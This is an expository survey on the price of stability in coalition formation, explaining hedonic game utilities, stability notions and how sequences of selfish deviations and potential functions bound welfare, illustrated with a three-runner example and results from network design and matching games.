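# Price of stability and welfare bounds for deviation dynamics in coalition formation

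## Coalitions, stable partitions and the price of stability

A hedonic game models how agents, such as people, firms or programs, sort themselves into groups. Each agent belongs to exactly one group and cares only about who else is in it. A grouping is stable if no agent wants to change groups. The price of stability is the highest total welfare of any grouping divided by the highest total welfare of a stable one. The ratio is 1 when the best stable grouping achieves the highest possible welfare, and 3 when it achieves only a third of that. Much of what researchers know about this ratio comes from studying how groupings change as agents make self-interested moves one at a time.

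*Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (de la Haye and Soheil, 2026) uses marathon training to motivate its model. Runners want a training group whose pace is close to their own, and there are few groups because there are few coaches. A smaller example with three runners is enough to illustrate most of the definitions below. Ada values running with Ben at 1 and running with Cleo at −3. Ben values each of the other two at 1, and Cleo values each of the other two at 3. If all three train together, Ada would rather run alone, but her leaving would make both of the others worse off.

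The idea goes back to Greenberg and Dreze (1980), who, in *Hedonic Coalitions*, made each person's utility depend on both the goods they consumed and the coalition they belonged to. They examined when individuals have both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions, and introduced two concepts of individual stability. Later work mostly drops the goods and makes utility depend only on the coalition. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002) set out several of the stability notions for this simpler model in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, and most of the current terminology comes from their paper.

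### From values to utilities

Let $N$ be a set of $n$ agents. A coalition is any non-empty subset of $N$, and a partition $\pi$ splits $N$ into disjoint coalitions. We write $\pi(i)$ for the coalition that contains agent $i$. Three agents have five possible partitions: everyone alone, everyone together (the grand coalition), and three that pair two agents and leave the third alone.

In the general model each agent has a ranking of all the coalitions it could belong to. There are $2^{n-1}$ of these, which for 20 agents is already more than half a million, so nobody can write the rankings out for a game of any size. The usual remedy is to let agent $i$ assign a number $v_i(j)$ to every other agent $j$ and to compute the utility $u_i(C)$ of a coalition $C$ from those numbers. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, give the three standard formulas side by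 side. In an additively separable game, utility is the plain sum:

$$u_i(C)=\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}} v_i(j).$$

A fractional game divides the sum by the size of the coalition, agent $i$ included:

$$u_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}} v_i(j).$$

A modified fractional game divides it by the number of *other* members, and gives an agent who is alone a utility of 0:

$$u_i(C)=\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}} v_i(j).$$

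For Cleo in the group of three, the sum is 3 + 3 = 6. Her utility is 6 in the additively separable game, 6/3 = 2 in the fractional game and 6/2 = 3 in the modified fractional game.

The choice of divisor can change which coalitions are stable. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with six agents who form two triangles of friends, where each agent also has one friend in the other triangle. Agents value each friend at 1 and everyone else at 0, so this is an unweighted graph game with agents as nodes and friendships as edges. With fractional utilities, each agent gets 2/3 in its triangle and 3/6 = 1/2 in the grand coalition, so everyone prefers the triangles. With additive utilities, each agent gets 2 in its triangle and 3 in the grand coalition, so everyone prefers the grand coalition. With modified fractional utilities, the values are 1 and 3/5, so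 everyone prefers the triangles again.

When no agent assigns a negative value to another, additive utilities never give an agent a reason to want a smaller group, and the grand coalition is a trivial answer. Under averaging, an agent may prefer a smaller group, because adding someone it values below its current average lowers that average. Aziz and colleagues illustrate this with bakers and millers choosing a neighbourhood, where a miller wants many bakers and few competing millers nearby and so cares about the proportion of each. In a group of $m$ mutual friends, the fractional formula gives each member $(m-1)/m$, which grows with $m$ and so gives friends a reason to gather in large cliques, whereas the modified formula gives each member exactly 1 for any $m \ge 2$.

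Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities, $SW(\pi)=\sum_{i\in N}u_i(\pi(i))$, and a social optimum is a partition that maximises it. For the three runners, with additive utilities from here on, the welfare of the five partitions is easy to list:

| Partition | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {Ada, Ben}, {Cleo} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
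| {Ada, Cleo}, {Ben} | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| {Ada}, {Ben, Cleo} | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| {Ada, Ben, Cleo} | −2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The social optimum is the grand coalition, at Ada's expense.

### Who has to agree to a move

In a single-agent deviation, one agent leaves its coalition to join another or to form a new one alone, and it must end up strictly better off. The stability notions based on these deviations differ only in whose consent the agent needs. A member withholds consent only if the move would make that member worse off.

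A partition is Nash stable if no agent would gain by any move, with or without the consent of others. The partition {Ada, Ben}, {Cleo} is not Nash stable, because Cleo gains 6 by joining the pair and does not need Ada's consent. The grand coalition is not Nash stable either, because Ada would gain by leaving. The only Nash stable partition is {Ada}, {Ben, Cleo}. Ada would lose by joining the pair, and Ben and Cleo are each indifferent between their present partner and Ada.

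Under individual stability, any member of the coalition that the mover wants to join can veto the move. Ada can therefore keep Cleo out, so the partition {Ada, Ben}, {Cleo} is also stable.

Contractual Nash stability instead gives the veto to the members who are left behind. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, suggest criminal gangs as an example, since joining one is plausibly easier than getting permission to leave. Under this rule, Ben and Cleo can stop Ada from leaving the grand coalition, so it is stable. But Cleo can again join Ada and Ben against their will, because she leaves nobody behind who could veto the move.

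Contractual individual stability requires the consent of both coalitions. All three of the partitions just discussed pass this test. The other two fail even here: from {Ada, Cleo}, {Ben}, for example, Ben wants to join the other two and both of them are glad to have him. (The runners rank their possible groups exactly as the players do in an example that Sung and Dimitrov work through. The numbers are an addition, so that there is welfare to compare.)

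Zech and Bullinger treat the four notions as extreme cases of a voting scheme with two quotas, $q_{\text{out}}$ and $q_{\text{in}}$. A player may move only if at least a share $q_{\text{out}}$ of the non-indifferent members of the coalition it leaves favour the departure, and at least a share $q_{\text{in}}$ of the non-indifferent members of the coalition it joins favour the arrival. Setting both quotas to 0 gives Nash stability, setting both to 1 gives contractual individual stability, and setting both to one half gives majority rule.

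Agents can also move in groups, which leads to two notions of stability that are easy to confuse. A partition is core stable if no set of agents would all strictly gain by leaving to form a coalition of their own. It is $k$-strong Nash stable if no set of at most $k$ agents can all gain by changing coalitions at the same time, where each agent may join a new or existing coalition and they need not all go to the same one. With $k=1$ this is ordinary Nash stability, and with $k=n$ it is called strong Nash stability. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2018) point out in *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* that the core is more realistic where newcomers need permission to enter an existing group.

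In the runners example, the partition {Ada}, {Ben, Cleo} is core stable but not 2-strong Nash stable. It is core stable because any new group that Ben or Cleo would prefer has to include Ada, and she would refuse. It is not 2-strong Nash stable because Ben and Cleo can both join Ada without her consent, which raises Ben's utility from 1 to 2 and Cleo's from 3 to 6. No partition of this game is 2-strong Nash stable, since in each of the other four some runner gains by moving alone.

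Core stability and Nash stability do not imply each other. The partition {Ada, Ben}, {Cleo} is core stable but not Nash stable. In the six-agent graph of Aziz and colleagues, with fractional utilities, the grand coalition is Nash stable because an agent who leaves alone gets 0. It is not core stable because three friends from one triangle would all gain by leaving together.

### Sequences of moves

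Deviation dynamics are sequences of such moves. Agents deviate one at a time from some starting partition, and the process stops only when no agent has a deviation left, so that the partition is stable. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Stable Outcomes in Fractional Hedonic Games*, distinguish two versions. In better-response dynamics, each mover can choose any coalition that improves its utility. In best-response dynamics, each mover chooses a coalition that gives it the highest utility available. A game has the finite improvement property if every better-response sequence is finite, whatever the starting partition and the order of moves. Any game with this property has a Nash stable partition, because the process must end.

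The converse fails, as a game with three runners shows. Everyone starts alone. Cleo joins Ada and gains 3. Ada then leaves to run alone, which raises her utency from −3 to 0. Everyone is alone again, and Cleo can join Ada once more. So this game lacks the finite improvement property although it has a Nash stable partition. But the loop requires Ada to run alone when her best response to Cleo's arrival is to join Ben, for a utility of 1. If every mover picks a best response, the longest possible sequence has four moves: Cleo joins Ada, Ada joins Ben, Cleo follows, and Ada leaves to run alone. The partition is then {Ada}, {Ben, Cleo}, and nobody moves again.

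Best responses can also cycle in some games, as later sections show. A common way to rule out cycles is to find a potential function, which assigns each partition a number that rises with every deviation. Because there are finitely many partitions, the number cannot rise forever, so the deviations must end.

### The two ratios

Write $\pi^*$ for a social optimum. For a given game and a given notion of stability,

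$$\text{PoS}=\min_{\pi\ \text{stable}}\frac{SW(\pi^*)}{SW(\pi)},\qquad \text{PoA}=\max_{\pi\ \text{stable}}\frac{SW(\pi^*)}{SW(\pi)}.$$

The price of stability is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the best stable partition, and the price of anarchy is the optimal welfare divided by that of the worst. Both require that stable partitions exist and have positive welfare, and they satisfy $1\le \text{PoS}\le \text{PoA}$. Some papers, including de la Haye and Soheil's, measure social cost instead of welfare. They divide the stable cost by the optimal cost, so the ratios are still at least 1.

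In the six-agent graph with fractional utilities, the partition into two triangles has a welfare of 6 × 2/3 = 4. It is socially optimal and Nash stable, so the price of stability is 1. The grand coalition is also Nash stable, with a welfare of 3. No Nash stable partition has lower welfare, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

For a class of games, each ratio is the supremum over the games in the class. So "the price of stability is at most 2" means that *every* game in the class has some stable partition with at least half the optimal welfare. One game with a high ratio, or a family of games with increasing ratios, is enough to prove a lower bound.

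Now suppose that the rules for moving become stricter, say because a mover suddenly needs somebody's consent. Every partition that was stable before is still stable, as nobody has gained a new move, and some further partitions may become stable. The best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of the smaller one, and the worst is at least as bad. So weakening the stability notion can only lower the price of stability or leave it alone, and can only raise the price of anarchy or leave it alone. The runners, whose optimum is 6, show both movements:

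| Stability notion | Consent needed from | Welfare of the stable partitions | PoS | PoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | nobody | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Individual | receiving coalition | 4, 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Contractual Nash | abandoned coalition | 6, 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Contractual individual | both | 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 3 |

In this game, letting the receiving coalition veto a move (individual stability) only does harm, because it makes stable the low-welfare partition in which Ada and Ben exclude Cleo. Letting the abandoned coalition veto a move (contractual Nash stability) makes the optimal partition stable. Neither effect holds in every game. Neither stability concept implies the other, since each admits a partition here that the other rules out.

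The same reasoning applies to deviations by groups. Every strong Nash stable partition is Nash stable, so the Nash price of stability is never above the strong price of stability, which is never above the strong price of anarchy. *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?* (2014) states this chain for a class of network games, and the same argument works for hedonic games. A lower bound on the welfare of any one strong Nash stable partition therefore gives an upper bound on the Nash price of stability, and Monaco and colleagues obtain one of their results on unweighted graphs this way. Conversely, a lower bound on the Nash price of stability is also a lower bound on the strong price of stability, because a game's best strong Nash stable partition cannot have higher welfare than its best Nash stable partition.

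All of this assumes that stable partitions exist under both notions. For the three runners, the 2-strong price of stability is undefined because no 2-strong stable partition exists. A Nash stable partition may not exist either. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) uses a running example in which three agents all prefer pairs to being alone and being alone to a group of three, while agent 1 likes agent 2 best, agent 2 likes agent 3 best, and agent 3 likes agent 1 best. Whichever pair forms, one of its members would rather be with the agent left over, who would accept. So no partition is Nash stable, individually stable or core stable. But if agents need their partner's consent to leave, any pair is stable.

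For a class of games, the comparison between the two suprema can fail if some games in the class have no partition that is stable in the stronger sense, because the suprema then run over different sets of games. Contractual individual stability is the only one of the four single-agent notions in the table that guarantees a stable partition in every hedonic game. Each move it permits makes one agent better off and none worse off, so the moves must eventually end.

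### Why look at the best stable partition?

Agents who sort themselves without guidance may end up in a bad stable partition, and the price of anarchy is the natural measure of the damage. The price of stability is relevant when someone can suggest a partition to them. The name comes from *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, in which Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied users sharing the cost of network links. They argued that such users are rarely left entirely to themselves, because a protocol proposes a joint solution, which each user can accept or defect from. The protocol's designer should then look for the best solution from which nobody will defect, and the price of stability measures how much the designer loses by meeting that condition. Anshelevich and colleagues describe this as a middle ground between central enforcement and anarchy.

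Bilò and colleagues extend the argument to coalitions. Suppose a running coach puts Ada, Ben and Cleo in one group. This partition is the social optimum, but it is unstable because Ada would leave. The best stable partition puts Ada on her own and has a welfare of 4. If the rules let a group refuse to release a member, the social optimum is stable no matter how unhappy Ada is.

The argument works only if the coach knows the runners' preferences and can find the best stable partition, which can be computationally hard in large games. The runners must also respond as the stability notion assumes. Bilò and colleagues defend Nash stability for settings where agents cannot coordinate their moves, but if Ben and Cleo can agree to turn up at Ada's session together, a proposal that is only Nash stable will not hold.

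A coach who cannot compute the best stable partition could also announce the social optimum and let the runners move as they like. With these three runners, Ada leaves, nobody else moves, and the group reaches the best Nash stable partition in one step.

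## How a sequence of deviations bounds the price of stability

When Ada left the coach's group of three, total welfare fell from 6 to 4 and nobody wanted to move again. That single move already proves that the price of stability in this game is at most 6/4 = 1.5, because the best stable partition is at least as good as the one the runners happened to reach. The same reasoning covers a whole class of games if one can limit how much welfare the moves destroy on the way. Write OPT for the welfare of the social optimum. The argument then needs three things:

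1. a starting partition $\pi_0$ with $SW(\pi_0)\ge \text{OPT}/a$, for some $a\ge 1$;
2. a proof that some sequence of moves from $\pi_0$ ends in a stable partition $\pi_T$;
3. a proof that the moves lose at most a factor $b$, so that $SW(\pi_T)\ge SW(\pi_0)/b$.

Together these give $SW(\pi_T)\ge \text{OPT}/(ab)$, and the price of stability is at most $ab$.

Most proofs start at the social optimum, where $a=1$. The optimum may be very hard to compute, but it only has to exist for the proof to work. A proof that is also meant to give a fast algorithm often has to start from a worse outcome, and then $a$ exceeds 1. A worse start can also have a simple structure that makes the later moves easier to follow.

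The second part requires only one sequence that ends, so other sequences from the same start may run forever. The intermediate steps don't have to be moves that the agents would choose, since only the last partition has to be stable. Two of the proofs below use such steps.

The third part is usually the hard one. The proof needs a quantity that tracks the whole sequence, because even if each move does little damage, there may be many moves. If every move could reduce welfare by 1%, 300 moves could leave about 5% of it.

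### Potential functions

Suppose a potential function $\Phi$ rises with every deviation and also stays within constant factors of welfare, so that for every partition

$$A\cdot SW(\pi)\le \Phi(\pi)\le B\cdot SW(\pi),\qquad 0<A\le B.$$

Start at the optimum $\pi^*$ and let the agents move until they reach a stable partition $\pi$. Then

$$B\cdot SW(\pi)\ \ge\ \Phi(\pi)\ \ge\ \Phi(\pi^*)\ \ge\ A\cdot SW(\pi^*),$$

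and the price of stability is at most $B/A$. Here one function does two jobs: it proves that the moves end and it limits the loss. Welfare may go up and down along the way, but it can't finish below a share $A/B$ of where it began. In symmetric additively separable games welfare itself rises with every deviation, so $A=B=1$ and the bound is 1.

The method comes from the network design game of Anshelevich and colleagues. They took the potential function from Rosenthal, who had used it to prove that stable outcomes exist, and noticed that it also says something about how good those outcomes are. In their game, $k$ users each choose a path between two endpoints of their own, and the users of a link $e$ split its cost $c_e$ equally. Users minimise cost, so all the inequalities flip and the potential has to fall with each move. If $x_e$ users share link $e$, the potential is

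$$\Phi=\sum_e c_e\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{x_e}\right)=\sum_e c_e\,H(x_e),$$

where $H(x)$ stands for the sum of the first $x$ terms. A user who joins a link that already has $x$ users pays $c_e/(x+1)$, which is exactly the term that joining adds to the sum. A user who leaves a link removes the last term, which is the share that this user was paying. The change in $\Phi$ therefore equals the change in the mover's own cost, even though the move also changes what other users pay.

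Every link in use contributes at least $c_e$ and at most $c_e H(k)$ to the potential, so $\text{cost}\le\Phi\le H(k)\cdot\text{cost}$. A sequence of moves that starts at the cheapest network must therefore end in a stable network that costs at most $H(k)$ times as much. $H(k)$ grows roughly like the natural logarithm of $k$ and is about 2.9 for ten users and 7.5 for a thousand.

One of their examples shows that the bound is tight. All $k$ users start from the same node. User $i$ has a private route of cost $1/i$, and there is also a common route of cost $1+\varepsilon$. The total cost is lowest when everyone shares the common route. But then user $k$ pays $(1+\varepsilon)/k$, slightly more than the $1/k$ cost of the private route, and switches to it. The remaining users now each pay $(1+\varepsilon)/(k-1)$, so user $k-1$ switches too, and so on until nobody uses the common route. The total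 cost is then $H(k)$, and no other outcome is stable.

### Which stable outcomes the bound covers

The chain of inequalities uses only $\Phi(\pi)\ge\Phi(\pi^*)$, so it holds for every stable partition whose potential is at least that of the optimum, however the agents reached it. The partition that maximises the potential is always one of these. It is stable because any deviation would raise the potential, which is already at its maximum. Many papers leave out the moves and bound the welfare of this partition or, in cost games, the cost of the outcome that minimises the potential.

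The bound does not apply to stable outcomes with a worse potential, which agents may reach from a different starting point. Suppose $k$ users travel from the same source to the same destination and can use either a link of cost 1 or a link of cost $k$. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching, and together the users pay $k$ times the optimal cost. Outcomes reached from an arbitrary start need separate arguments, which a later section gives.

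The potential-minimising outcome may also cost more than the best stable one. Disser, Feldmann and colleagues (2012), in *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability*, constructed a three-player network in which the outcome with the lowest potential costs 1.634 times the optimum. The optimum is also stable, so the price of stability in that game is 1. Following deviations from the optimum gives this bound exactly, because there are none to follow, whereas analysing the potential minimiser cannot give a bound below 1.634.

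In larger networks the gap can grow without limit. Consider undirected networks in which every node has a user and all users want to reach the same node. Kawase and Makino showed that the ratio of the potential minimiser's cost to the optimal cost can grow with the number of users, though extremely slowly. Bilò and coauthors later proved that the price of stability of these networks is bounded by a constant, which required finding a better stable outcome than the potential minimiser.

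The potential minimiser has a potential no higher than that of any other outcome, but the basic proof compares it only with the optimum. Comparing it with more outcomes can tighten the bound. Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, used $n$ more outcomes in undirected networks with $n$ players. In the simplest case, the $i$-th of these outcomes sends every other player along optimal links to player $i$'s starting point, then along player $i$'s own path, and then along optimal links to their own destination. Adding up the $n$ extra inequalities lowers the bound from $H(n)$ to about $H(n/2)$. For large $n$ this is a reduction of about 0.69, which is small but much larger than the earlier improvement by Disser and colleagues, who reduced the bound by a fraction of order $1/n^4$.

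### A selfish move that lowers welfare

In fractional games, welfare can't serve as the potential because a move that helps the mover can lower the total. Bilò and colleagues give an example of an unweighted graph game with ten agents, $y_1,\dots,y_7$, $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Each of $y_1,y_2,y_3$ is friends with each of $y_4,\dots,y_7$ and with $x$. Also, $x$ is friends with $z_1$, and $z_1$ with $z_2$. The graph is bipartite, since every friendship is between one of $y_1,y_2,y_3,z_1$ and one of the other six agents.

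The social optimum puts the seven $y$ agents in one coalition and $x,z_1,z_2$ in the other. In this partition $x$ has one friend in a group of three, for a utility of 1/3. It moves to join the $y$ agents because it would then have three friends in a group of eight, for a utility of 3/8.

| Agent | Utility at the optimum | Utility after $x$ moves |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1,y_2,y_3$ (each) | 4/7 | 5/8 |
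| $y_4,\dots,y_7$ (each) | 3/7 | 3/8 |
| $x$ | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| $z_1$ | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| $z_2$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Social welfare | 100/21 ≈ 4.762 | 19/4 = 4.75 |

The mover $x$ gains 1/24. Its three new friends gain 3/56 each, but the other four $y$ agents lose 3/56 each, because $x$ is not their friend and makes their group larger. In the old coalition, the loss to $z_1$ and the gain to $z_2$ cancel out. Total welfare therefore falls by 1/84. This loss comes entirely from dividing by group size. With additive utilities, the same move would *raise* total welfare by 4, since $x$ trades one friendship for three and each friendship counts for both friends.

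Nobody wants to move after this. Going back would give $x$ only 1/3. If $z_1$ followed $x$ into the large group, it would have one friend among nine members, for a utility of 1/9 instead of 1/2. All the others already have every friend they could find in another coalition, or have none there. The new partition is therefore Nash stable, and the price of stability is at most

$$\frac{100/21}{19/4}=\frac{400}{399}\approx 1.0025.$$

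To show that the ratio is exactly 400/399, Bilò and colleagues also had to rule out a stable partition with welfare above 19/4. They consider three cases. If $x$ is separated from both $z$ agents, then $z_1$ and $z_2$ do best as a pair, and the other eight agents do best together because merging two groups never lowers welfare if, in each group and in the merged one, everyone on one side is friends with everyone on the other. Welfare is then at most 19/4. If $x$ is separated from all the $y$ agents, only the optimum has welfare above 19/4, and it isn't stable. If $x$ shares a coalition with agents of both kinds, welfare is below 19/4.

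A loss of a quarter of one percent hardly matters in practice, but it shows that unweighted bipartite fractional games don't always have a stable social optimum. A more serious problem for the potential method is that best responses can cycle on some unweighted bipartite graphs, so those games have no potential function of any kind.

### Proofs that control the moves

Without a potential function, one can still choose which agents move and in what order, and another measure of progress may then work. One option is to list all utilities from lowest to highest and compare two lists at the first place where they differ. The list improves whenever the mover gains and everyone the move hurts still ends up above the mover's old utility. In the ten-agent example, the lowest utility rises from 1/3 to 3/8, so the list improves even though the total falls. Bilò and colleagues use this measure for graphs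 without triangles, where they keep the agents in star-shaped coalitions and let only certain members move. This measure proves that the moves end, but bounding total welfare requires a separate argument.

Another option is to move several agents at once. *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games* (Anshelevich and Zhu, 2020) does this in a model of internet exchange points, the sites where internet providers connect their networks to swap traffic. Each provider joins at most one site and pays a connection cost that depends on the provider and the site. Two providers $i$ and $j$ that don't share a site each pay a further cost $w(i,j)$. The providers at a site form a coalition much as in a hedonic game, except that they also care which site they are at.

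If running a site costs nothing, the potential method shows that the price of stability is at most 2. The potential $\Phi$ is the sum of all connection costs plus $w(i,j)$ for each separated pair. Both providers in a separated pair pay $w(i,j)$, so the social cost counts it twice and lies between $\Phi$ and $2\Phi$.

An example with two providers and one site shows that this bound is tight. Connecting costs the first provider 0 and the second $1+\varepsilon$, and separation costs each of them 1. The optimum has both at the site, for a total cost of $1+\varepsilon$. But the second provider saves $\varepsilon$ by leaving, after which each has a cost of 1 and the total is 2. The price of anarchy in this model is unbounded. If both can connect for free, the optimal cost is 0, but they can remain outside the site at a total cost of 2 because neither gains by joining alone.

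Suppose each site also has a fixed running cost, which a coordinator splits among its users in any way that covers it. A provider may then leave a site just to escape its share of the bill, and such a move can raise the potential. Anshelevich and Zhu therefore build a sequence that starts at the optimum. They add the running costs of all open sites to the potential. They first let providers move between open sites, ignoring running costs, as long as somebody gains. Each move lowers the new potential. When the moves stop, Anshelevich and Zhu calculate the most that each provider would pay to stay at its site instead of taking its next-best option.

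If these amounts cover the site's running cost, the coordinator can recover that cost without charging any provider more than its limit, and everybody stays. If they don't, the site closes and all its users move to their next-best options at the same time. The potential falls again, because the saved running cost exceeds the total its users would have paid to stay. The two steps repeat until the charges can cover the running cost of every open site. The final cost is still at most twice the optimum.

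The closures are a proof technique and need not match how users would behave. No matter how the coordinator split a failing site's bill, at least one user would want to leave, but others might be happy to stay. So the bound of 2 holds for the best stable outcome, but it doesn't guarantee that providers acting on their own would reach that outcome.

If the coordinator can pay providers to stay where they are, it can also keep the optimum in place. Anshelevich and Zhu prove that the total payment needed is at most $1-\tfrac25\text{PoS}$ times the optimal cost, where PoS is the price of stability. When the price of stability is 2, this bound is a fifth of the optimal cost. In the two-provider example, a payment of $\varepsilon$ is enough.

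### Matching old pairs to new ones

A third kind of proof follows each piece of the optimum separately. *Friendship, Altruism, and Reward Sharing in Stable Matching and Contribution Games* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Hoefer, 2018) studies players in a social network who pair up with a neighbour. If $u$ and $v$ form a pair, each receives the reward $r_{uv}$. Players also care about others, so each player's utility is its own reward plus $\alpha_1$ times the rewards of its neighbours and $\alpha_2$ times the rewards of players two steps away, with $1\ge\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge0$. (More distant players can count as well, but they don't affect the bound.) Social welfare is the sum of the rewards, without the concern for others. A matching is stable if no two neighbours would both rather be with each other than stay as they are.

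The sequence starts from the matching with the highest total reward. At each step, among the pairs who want to match with each other, the pair with the highest reward does so and leaves any old partners single. (If $\alpha_1\neq\alpha_2$, the proof uses a slightly looser test of who wants to match, so some steps may not be real deviations.) The sequence ends after $O(m^2)$ steps, where $m$ is the number of edges. If the pairs move in an arbitrary order instead, the sequence can be exponentially long, even from the optimum.

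To bound the loss, we first assign each pair in the optimal matching to itself. Whenever a deviation breaks up a pair, we reassign all the optimal pairs assigned to it to the new pair. Players never leave a partner for a lower reward, so the new pair's reward is at least as high as that of the pair it broke up. Welfare can therefore fall below the optimum only if several optimal pairs end up assigned to the same final pair.

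This can happen when $u$ leaves $w$ and $v$ leaves $z$ to form a pair. For $u$ to agree, the gain from its better partner has to outweigh its concern for the pair that $v$ breaks up:

$$(1+\alpha_1)\,(r_{uv}-r_{uw})>(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)\,r_{vz}.$$

On the left is the rise in reward, which $u$ counts in full for itself and with weight $\alpha_1$ for whoever is its partner. On the right is the old reward that $v$, one step away, and $z$, two steps away, give up. The same inequality holds for $v$ with the roles exchanged. Adding the two gives

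$$r_{uw}+r_{vz}<\frac{2+2\alpha_1}{1+2\alpha_1+\alpha_2}\,r_{uv}.$$

So when one new pair replaces two old pairs, the loss is at most this factor. The order of the steps ensures that no final pair replaces three optimal ones. A second merger involving the same pair would have to create a pair with a strictly higher reward, but a step that breaks up two pairs never creates a pair with a higher reward than one created earlier. The factor therefore bounds the loss for the whole matching, and the bound is tight.

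For selfish players the bound is 2. For example, suppose four players are in a row, and the reward is 1 for each outer pair and slightly more than 1 for the middle pair. The middle two players leave their partners for each other, which loses about half the total reward. The bound falls to 6/5 if $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=1/2$, and some optimal matching is stable if both are 1. The price of anarchy is 2 for all values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, so concern for others improves the guarantee for the best stable matching but not for the worst.

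### Games with no stable outcome

A proof that completes all three parts also shows that a stable partition exists. If the moves may never end, there may be no stable partition, and the price of stability is then undefined without a convention. Bilò and colleagues define the ratio only for games that have a stable partition. This is the simplest choice, but a bound for a class of games then doesn't cover the games in that class that have no stable partition.

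Chen and Roughgarden (2006), in *Network Design with Weighted Players*, study a version of the network game in which users with more traffic pay a larger share of each link's cost. They show that some games with only three such users have no stable outcome. In some games that do have one, every stable outcome costs on the order of $W$ times the optimum, where $W$ is the total weight of the users and the lightest user has weight 1.

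Chen and Roughgarden also consider sink equilibria, which are sets of outcomes that best responses never leave once inside. These always exist, and one can average the cost over a random walk within the set. Chen and Roughgarden object that the price of stability is about proposing a single outcome that users will accept, whereas a user may be badly off most of the time within such a set. They object similarly to letting users choose paths at random, because each resulting path assignment might be one that some user wants to abandon.

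They settle on approximate stability, in which no user can cut its cost by more than a factor $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ lets more outcomes count as stable, including lower-cost ones. For $\alpha$ at least on the order of the logarithm of the largest weight, they find outcomes that are stable up to a factor of order $\alpha$ and cost at most on the order of $(\log W)/\alpha$ times the optimum. In the internet-exchange model, the optimum itself is stable for $\alpha=2$.

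When no stable outcome exists, the price of stability can instead be computed from a default outcome. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) models players who can pool their data to estimate an average. Each player decides whether to join a single coalition and how much noise to add to its own data for privacy. For some levels of variance in the data, no coalition is Nash stable, and the paper then computes the price of stability using the cost of no data sharing, where each player relies on its own data point.

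This default is reasonable in their model. No player would leave it to form a coalition of one, because that would only add noise to the player's own estimate. The default also makes little difference to the main result. In the standard case, where the privacy cost doesn't depend on the size of the coalition, the default and the best stable coalition (if one exists) both have a social cost proportional to $n$ in the worst case, for a large population of $n$ players. A central planner could reduce the cost to the order of $n^{2/3}$, so the ratio can grow like $n^{1/3}$ either way.

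The same convention would not work for most hedonic games in this literature, which use welfare instead of cost. The natural default in those games is for everyone to stay alone, which gives a welfare of 0 and would make the price of stability infinite whenever the optimum is positive.

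## Symmetric additively separable games: selfish moves that raise total welfare

An additively separable game is symmetric if any two agents $i$ and $j$ value each other equally, so that $v_i(j)=v_j(i)$. One number $w_{ij}$ per pair then describes the whole game. The three runners' game is not symmetric, because Ada values Cleo at −3 and Cleo values Ada at 3. An example of a symmetric game is two colleagues who split the proceeds of their joint work equally.

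In such a game a selfish move always raises total welfare, as Bogomolnaia and Jackson observed. Suppose agent $i$ leaves coalition $C$ to join coalition $D$, which may be empty, and gains

$$d=\sum_{j\in D}w_{ij}-\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}}w_{ij}>0.$$

Each member $j$ of $D$ gains $w_{ij}$, and each agent $j$ left behind in $C$ loses $w_{ij}$. The move affects nobody else, so the other agents together gain $d$, the same amount as $i$, though some of them may lose individually. Social welfare therefore rises by $2d$. *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (2019) points out that welfare equals twice the total value of the pairs inside coalitions. The move raises that total by $d$, which gives the same result.

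Welfare is therefore a potential function, so every sequence of deviations ends. A social optimum maximises this potential, so it is Nash stable and the price of stability is 1. The optimum is also stable under every consent rule.

The result also helps a coach who can't find the optimum. If the coach announces a good partition instead, the agents may rearrange themselves, but total welfare can only go up. They may take a very long time to stop moving, which a later section discusses.

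Similar arguments work outside hedonic games. *Schelling Games on Graphs* (2019) studies agents who occupy the nodes of a graph and care about their neighbours. If an agent's utility is $\alpha$ times its number of neighbouring friends minus $\beta$ times its number of neighbouring enemies, with $\alpha,\beta\ge0$, the game has a potential function. The price of stability is 1 if no agent is stubborn. It can exceed 1 if some agents are stubborn and never move, because the potential includes utilities for them as if they were players. De la Haye and Soheil use the same argument to prove that the price of stability is 1 in some games in which two agents swap places.

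The factor of 2 depends on each value belonging to a pair. Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, assigns a value $w(T)$ to every possible team $T$, and gives each agent the total value of the teams that contain it and lie inside its coalition. His example is a police department whose chief assembles teams within each subdivision, where how well a team works together may not be a sum of values between pairs. The total value of all teams inside coalitions, counting each team once, is a potential. A selfish move raises it by exactly the mover's gain, so a Nash stable partition always exists. But welfare counts a pair's value twice and a trio's three times, so it is no longer proportional to the potential.

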